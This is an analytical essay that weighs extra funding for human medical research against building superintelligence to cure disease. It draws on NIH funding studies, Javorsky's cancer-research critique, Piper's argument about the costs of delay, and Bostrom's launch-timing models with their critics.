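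The search for an HIV vaccine shows how little urgency and money can do without the right knowledge. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years. Funders have since spent well over $10 billion, but four decades of trials have not produced an approved vaccine. The virus changes too quickly, and almost nobody clears it naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy.

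The wartime medical programme of the 1940s fits the same pattern. It got penicillin into mass production and developed malaria treatments by managing everything from research to manufacturing. But according to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, Vannevar Bush, who led the wartime research effort, stressed that many of its successes relied on prewar basic research. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the first grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), complained that in wartime "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed".

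These few famous cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a funder can greatly speed up the final step from a known mechanism to a working product, especially if success can be tested quickly. For diseases nobody understands yet, the money mainly pays for research that might make such fast development possible later.

### What an extra dollar buys

The returns to research funding are hard to measure because agencies give money to fields that already look promising. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, get around this by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. Reviewers rank applications within a scientific field, but each NIH institute funds research on its own group of diseases from its own budget. One of two equally good applications can therefore be funded and the other rejected, depending on which institute each goes to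 and what else that institute has to fund that year, so some areas of research get extra money essentially by luck.

An extra $10 million of this kind led to between two and three more patents at drug and biotechnology companies. About half were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, which supports Van Slyke's point about bypaths. It also means that someone who funds research on only one disease can't expect all the benefits to be for that disease.

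The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that a permanent 10% cut in the NIH's funding for external preclinical research would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%, or two a year. The full effect would take about 30 years to appear. If the same relationship held for increases, and for much larger changes, doubling this funding would bring about 35% more drugs. This is much less than the proportional gain that Benjamin Jones's model assumes from increasing a whole research budget, but the NIH is only one funder, and companies pay for most drug trials.

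In a 2025 study in *Science*, Azoulay, Sampat, Danielle Li and Matt Clancy examined what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller. The US government had proposed a cut of that size. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used reviewers' scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. They then looked for links between these "at-risk" grants and the 557 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2023.

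| Link to research that the NIH paid for | Share of drugs |
|---|---|
| Patents cite at least one publication from any NIH grant | 59.4% |
| Patents cite at least one publication from an at-risk grant | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of the patents' citations are to at-risk research | 11.7% |
| Patents directly acknowledge support from an at-risk grant | 2.5% |

Most headlines used the 51.4% figure, which is a poor measure of how many drugs would have been lost with a smaller NIH. If a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers, and at-risk grants produced 40% of such papers, the chance that at least one of the four came from an at-risk grant is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Among drugs with any NIH citation, the share that cite at least one paper from an at-risk grant is almost exactly the same. Many of these drugs would have arrived anyway, perhaps later, and MIT News reports that the researchers warn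 against reading a citation as proof that a drug depended on the grant.

The lower figures may be underestimates because they leave out research that influenced a drug through several steps. Gleevec is among the drugs that depend on at-risk research, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut might thwart new medicines*. If grants that reviewers ranked low appear in drug patents about as often as their share of all grants would predict, the next applications below the funding line are probably worth funding too.

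Extra public money seems to help less once a drug is in trials. *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding* found no significant link between NIH funding at that stage and a drug's chance of approval, but a strong link with private funding. Companies put more into drugs that are already doing well, so this doesn't show that private money works better.

### Training, space, paperwork and missing data

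An American who starts a doctorate in biology typically needs about six years to finish it and several more as a junior researcher before running a laboratory. By then, they have usually had to specialise narrowly because there is so much to learn. Most scientists are in their forties when they win their first major NIH grant. A funder who wants more trained researchers than already exist therefore has to wait a decade or longer, which is as long as many forecasters expect it to take to develop AI that can do research.

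Each new scientist also needs somewhere to work. US grants include an extra payment to the university for buildings, electricity and administrative staff. When the NIH tried to cap this payment at 15% of a grant's other costs in 2025, IFP's *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks* put the loss at $4 billion a year and warned that universities might have to close laboratories. Paying for scientists without paying for their buildings would have a similar result.

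In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US universities and agencies, leading researchers said that administrative requirements took up 44% of their time on federal projects. Halving that share would raise their time for research from 56% to 78%, a factor of 1.4. Anthropic expects about the same gain in chemistry if everybody uses today's AI. Halving the paperwork would speed up a whole laboratory by less, though, because students and junior researchers do most of the experiments and little of the paperwork.

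Scientists spend much of their grant-writing effort on applications that fail. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian scientists spent 550 working years on proposals for a single round of health grants in 2012, and about four out of five proposals failed. Reviewers also tend to prefer safe projects. Sampat traces this complaint back to a 1976 NIH study, and IFP argues that the grant system made it hard for Katalin Karikó to pursue the mRNA research that Covid vaccines later relied on.

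Longer, more flexible funding may produce more discoveries for the same money. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists with such funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, to similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary NIH grants. The Howard Hughes scientists wrote about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%, but also more papers that drew few citations. The true effect is probably smaller, because the institute may have picked people who were about to do well. Still, reforms like this cost little and can start at once.

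Some research is hard to speed up because nobody has collected the data it needs. Griffin and colleagues describe a chronic lack of data on most of the natural and social world. For example, human proteins can differ by a single building block in 71 million ways, and laboratory tests of the effects often cover one protein at a time. A DeepMind model classified 89% of these variants as likely harmful or likely harmless, but researchers still test variants and use the model's predictions to choose which ones.

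Extra money can sometimes shorten a study. Suppose researchers need blood samples from 1,000 people who later developed a certain disease, and one in 1,000 people develops it each year. The study would take ten years with 100,000 volunteers and five with 200,000. Adding volunteers wouldn't do much to speed up a study of whether a blood test can detect dementia early, though, because the disease takes decades to appear.

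### Are there already more scientists than laboratories can equip?

Supporters of speeding up human research directly sometimes argue that the time it takes to train scientists hardly matters, because there are already more good scientists than anyone will pay to equip. This seems to be mostly true in US medical research. Only about one in five applications for the NIH's main research grants succeeded in the early 2020s, and many people with doctorates in biology leave research because they can't find a permanent post.

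But rejected grant applications don't prove that scientists are idle. One person may send in several, and many unsuccessful applicants have other grants or teaching to do. In OpenAI's survey, more respondents complained about a lack of time or staff than about a lack of funding. Both complaints fit the claim, because a scientist with a laboratory could use extra money to hire scientists without one. The claim is less likely to hold for scarce specialities, such as making superconducting magnets, where a sudden rise in budgets might mostly raise salaries.

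A sudden rise in funding can also produce more scientists than later budgets can support. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and universities built laboratories and hired people to fill them. Then the budget stopped growing. A scientist's chance of getting funding fell by a third between 2003 and 2006, according to *The Impact of National Institutes of Health Funding on U.S. Cardiovascular Disease Research*. Today's surplus of scientists is partly the result of such swings.

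*Science, interrupted* found that even a delay in renewing a grant led laboratories to cut back their research, though those with other grants coped better. The paper also cites an estimate that about 70% of US research groups get at least 90% of their money from the federal government. By May 2025 the government had ended more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a think tank, and some universities paused hiring and delayed clinical trials. Restoring that work would be one of the quickest ways to speed up medical research, as long as the teams are still together. To expand research further, the budget could grow by 7% a year, which would double it in ten years, about as long as it takes to train the additional researchers.

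## Which route to back: the arguments from money and from delay

Critics of the AI companies say that the money spent on superintelligence would save more lives if it went to medical research. Supporters reply that the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more people die whom it could have saved. The critics assume that money not spent on AI would go to medicine, and the supporters assume that human researchers would take much longer to find the same treatments.

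### Javorsky's case that intelligence isn't what cancer research lacks

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) sets out her full argument that intelligence isn't the main bottleneck in cancer research. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill, about 20% of patients with the disease survived for five years, and 14 years later the figure was 21.9%.

Javorsky also argues that biology has no first principles to calculate from. Chess has complete rules and physicists know many laws of nature, but nobody has rules for predicting what a new drug will do in a patient. She writes that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the whole Earth covered in AI chips, so researchers have to measure instead.

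She is probably right that exact simulation is hopeless, but AI can often do without it. AlphaFold2 learned from experimental structures instead, so its success supports her claims about data more than her claims about first principles.

Data on cancer are much worse than data on protein structures. Hospitals keep electronic records largely for billing. According to Javorsky, up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people. An AI that learned from this literature would learn its mistakes too. Researchers also know little about healthy bodies, because most people see a doctor only when they are ill.

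Javorsky's main example of bad incentives is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI's help and reported in 2020. Patients still can't get it. She blames the economics, arguing that a company can't expect to earn back the cost of trials because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve and patients take them only briefly. Antibiotics do have this problem, but halicin is a weak example of it, since even profitable drugs rarely reach patients within six years of discovery.

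Most of these obstacles slow human researchers as well. A company that can't make money from an antibiotic won't develop it, whether a person or an AI found it. Javorsky's argument is a reason to fix the obstacles before paying for more thinking, including more scientists, who she says are already in oversupply. To argue against the AI route in particular, she would also have to show that a very capable AI couldn't help remove the obstacles, and Amodei expects that it would help.

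Her historical evidence is weaker. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020, but says drug approvals stayed flat and cancer deaths barely fell. Doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year, which can't be true of useful knowledge. Drug approvals and US cancer death rates have also improved more than she suggests.

### Would the money go to cancer research?

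Javorsky compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3% of the projected spending.

The comparison exaggerates the gap between what the world spends on AI and on medicine. The National Cancer Institute is one public agency, while the $540 billion covers a whole industry. Much of that money pays for data centres that also run chatbots, coding tools, search and advertising. Drug companies worldwide spend roughly $300 billion a year on research and development, a large share of it on cancer. AI spending is 75 times the institute's budget but less than twice what drug companies spend on research and development.

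Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, suggested redirecting a third of the AI money to uses like better data and specialised tools. That would be $180 billion, or 25 times the institute's budget. But no single person or agency controls this money. Technology companies invest it because they expect to earn it back from many products, most of them unrelated to medicine. If they built fewer data centres, they would probably pay more to shareholders, borrow less or invest in other businesses. If 1% of the $180 billion reached cancer research, the gain would be $1.8 billion, which would be very welcome but is a quarter of the institute's budget rather than 25 times it.

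A government could move the money by taxing it. A 2% tax on $540 billion would raise $10.8 billion, enough to more than double the institute's budget. But the US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could double that budget with about 0.1% of its spending, without taxing AI. Congress could do this whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

AI and medicine compete more directly for venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. In her essay, Javorsky says biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, and in the interview she says venture funding for new biotech ideas is at a 10-year low. Both could be true, but the share is a poor measure of harm. If investors put $25 billion into biotech and $175 billion into everything else, biotech's share is 12.5%. If AI then attracts another $200 billion that would not otherwise have gone to start-ups, the share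 halves even though biotech still receives $25 billion. A fall in the amount is more worrying, but it may partly reflect higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in biotech.

The two routes also compete for public science budgets. Roytburg (2025) reports that the US government bet a billion dollars on two AI supercomputers, Lux and Discovery, for fusion, national defence and cancer treatment. That is about 14% of the National Cancer Institute's budget, and officials could have spent it on collecting patient data. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Roytburg that AI and big data could make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years, but that AI alone wouldn't solve it. If he is right, computers and data are both worth paying for.

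Private spending on AI can make the AI route cheaper for medicine. If companies build capable AI to sell coding tools, investors pay for its development and a cancer laboratory pays only for the time it uses. But if companies would build superintelligence anyway, they can't say that they are building it to cure cancer. Javorsky's comparison works better as a reply to that claim than as an estimate of how much money cancer research has lost.

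### Specialised tools and better data

*The Roadmap Forward* sets out Javorsky's alternative, a three-part plan. It starts with specialised AI models that already help, such as those that predict whether a compound is toxic, find early signs of cancer in scans and blood, or match patients to trials. It then recommends more funding for promising areas of cancer research and care. These include proven screening, vaccines against the viruses that cause some cancers, trials that test several drugs at once, and a national collection that links patients' genetic data, scans, treatments and outcomes. One aim is to cut the cost of CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells to attack cancer, from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000 by using donors' cells instead of each patient's own.

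The last part lists ten obstacles to medical progress. Javorsky considers one of them, finding reliable early predictors of how patients will do, the most valuable technical problem in medicine. Such predictors would make trials much shorter. She wants doctors to use well-founded predictors even before researchers have fully tested them, because some guidance is better than none. The heart drugs of the 1980s showed that this is risky.

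Her model for collecting data is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, with scans and thousands of measurements from blood samples. It has cost several hundred million pounds. A study ten times as large might cost several billion, which is less than companies spend on AI infrastructure in a week if they spend $540 billion a year. That money would be easy to find by the AI industry's standards, but shortening the 20 years would be much harder.

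The best reason to fund the direct route now is that some data takes years to collect. This reason holds even for a funder who expects AI to do most research by 2035. If researchers start collecting blood samples in 2027, a very capable AI could learn from eight years of them in 2035. If they wait until 2035 to start, it will have none. Better data would help both human researchers and AI, so a funder can pay for the samples without knowing which will be faster.

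Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, makes a related objection to the hope that AI will cure diseases quickly. However intelligent an AI is, it can't learn from biomedical data that nobody has collected. But better methods need less data, as AlphaFold2 showed, and a capable AI could choose which measurements to take so that a laboratory learns more from each one. Miller's objection still applies to slow diseases, because if nobody took a patient's blood sample 20 years before the diagnosis, no method can recover it.

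Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about the dangers of AI, makes a broader case in his post *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Von Wendt argues that people can have a wonderful future without it, and without the danger of losing control of it. This is plausible, especially since specialised AI models can take over many of the slowest calculations. But a person with cancer also needs new treatments to arrive in time. If they came 50 years later without AGI, most people alive today would die before getting them.

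### The lives lost to delay

In *The costs of caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper asks what people lose if they develop AI slowly. She reasons that if human researchers would have cured cancer by 2200, there is a good chance of a cure within years of building AI that can do the same research. Delaying that AI would then mean that people die of cancer who might have been cured. Piper also takes the dangers of AI seriously, so she weighs these deaths against the dangers and doesn't treat them as proof that companies should hurry.

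Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. Suppose superintelligence would lead to a cure in 2045 and human researchers would find one in 2075. Delaying superintelligence by a year would then lead to up to 10 million more deaths. If human researchers would also find a cure by 2045, the same delay would cause no additional cancer deaths. The number of deaths caused by delay therefore depends on how much later human researchers would find a cure.

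Javorsky also argues from delay, but for the other side. In her interview, she warned that people with cancer today can't wait for a future "genie" to save them. The two arguments are compatible as long as hope for superintelligence doesn't lead funders to neglect research they could pay for now.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies the argument from delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He argues that never building it isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

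His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below

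1 − (years left without superintelligence) / (years left with it)

This comes to 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the limit is 98.6%.

Nearly all of this result comes from ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A cure for cancer alone would add about three years to the average life, because most people it saved would later die of something else. The limit would then be 1 − 40/43, or 7%, even if human researchers would never have found a cure. Someone who accepts a large risk of extinction on these grounds is therefore betting that superintelligence would end ageing.

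Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.
- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

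If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. After that, each further year of waiting would lose more life to ordinary deaths than it would save by making the launch safer.

Very fast and very slow safety research both lead to short waits. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, unless the starting risk is so high that even a small reduction matters.

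Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences one at a time. The table uses figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for the case where risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What people value | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life equally | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
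| Later years less, by 3% a year | Launch now | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as much | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 11.1 years |
| Each extra year a little less than the one before | Launch now | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 12.5 years |

The waits change by only a few years from row to row, and the starting risk matters much more. Nobody knows what it is.

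Another model separates the time before superintelligence becomes possible from the time after. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after someone builds a system they could launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours developing the capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. This would work only if the developers could keep the finished system contained and their competitors agreed to wait.

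He doesn't present any of this as a policy. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent.

### The result depends on the gap between the routes

In the 97% calculation, human researchers working without superintelligence never extend life at all. To see how much this matters, suppose instead that they would reach the same medicine D years after a successful launch would have provided it, and with no risk of catastrophe. Everything else stays as in Bostrom's simplest model. The highest risk at which launching now still raises life expectancy is then

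97.1% × (1 − e^(−D/40))

| Human researchers reach the same medicine | Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year later | 1,366 | 2.4% |
| 5 years later | 1,240 | 11% |
| 10 years later | 1,099 | 21% |
| 20 years later | 865 | 38% |
| 50 years later | 430 | 69% |
| 100 years later | 152 | 89% |
| Never | 40 | 97% |

The limit falls from 97% to 2.4% across the rows, although only the gap between the two routes changes. Even 2.4% is too high, because it doesn't account for the option of waiting for safer AI.

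The same method shows the value of specialised AI models. Suppose superintelligence would need 20 years to end ageing and human researchers would need 60. The highest acceptable risk is then about 60%. If better tools and more money cut the human researchers' time to 30 years, that limit drops to 21%. Funding human researchers saves lives directly and weakens the case for gambling on superintelligence. Von Wendt and Javorsky are in effect claiming that the gap between the two timelines is small or that people can make it small, while Amodei and Piper think it is large.

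Bostrom accepts that the gap matters. He imagines people becoming confident that, without superintelligence, age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then reasonably wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. They would face today's death rate for five years and a tenth of it for the next 45, which adds up to the same risk as 9.5 years at today's rate. Fairly few people alive today would die during that wait, whereas most would if death rates stayed the same.

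He considers this more likely if superintelligence is still decades away. One of his reasons is that new medicines need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. But the treatments that superintelligence designs would need testing too, and in his main models death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Adding a delay for testing changes the limits less than one might expect, as long as the delay is the same for both routes. If each needed ten more years for trials, the limit for a ten-year gap would still be about 21%.

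When Bostrom posted the paper online, readers complained that he had worked out how slower ageing would change the best launch date but hadn't estimated how likely slower ageing was. The criticism is fair, because that likelihood largely determines which row of the table is closest to reality. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

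No evidence so far suggests that human researchers are five or ten years from ending ageing. Studies have found ways to lengthen animals' lives, but nobody has shown that a treatment slows ageing as a whole in people, and a trial that measured how long people live would take decades. The gap between the AI route and the human one may therefore be large if superintelligence can end ageing at all. If it can't, because the experiments take just as long whoever designs them, both routes are slow and the gap is small.

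### Who counts, and who decides

All these calculations count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and Bostrom is well known for arguing in earlier work that this matters enormously. The mathematician Olle Häggström is angry about this change of focus. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of publishing a case for speed while leaving himself room to say that he was only exploring one point of view.

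In reply to similar complaints online, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse this point of view as the whole truth. He thinks that it may be part of a more complete ethics, and that philosophers make progress by studying one part at a time. He also argued that, in practice, governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to all possible future people. Critics answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care a great deal about whether those generations exist.

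Even a little concern for future generations favors a longer wait. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people alive today live longest if they wait 9.4 years. If they were willing to give up 10% of their remaining life expectancy to protect future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

One critic compared two launches. The first has a 97% chance of killing everybody and a 3% chance of giving everybody 1,400 more years. The second is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 more years. The two are equal in the simplest model, because each person faces the same odds. Almost everybody would find the second launch monstrous, yet it is better for future generations, because somebody survives. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life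 expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people might be morally different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead.

The benefits might not reach everyone either. If only one person in ten received the longer life, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%. But the other nine would risk their lives for no benefit. Some readers also pointed out that a failed launch could leave people alive under permanent oppression, which could be worse than the deaths Bostrom counts.

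Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom measures people's welfare instead of asking them what they want. He expects most people would refuse the chance to live 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk of being killed by AI. In his view, nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Such a vote would divide people by age and health. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they are the least able to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer one.
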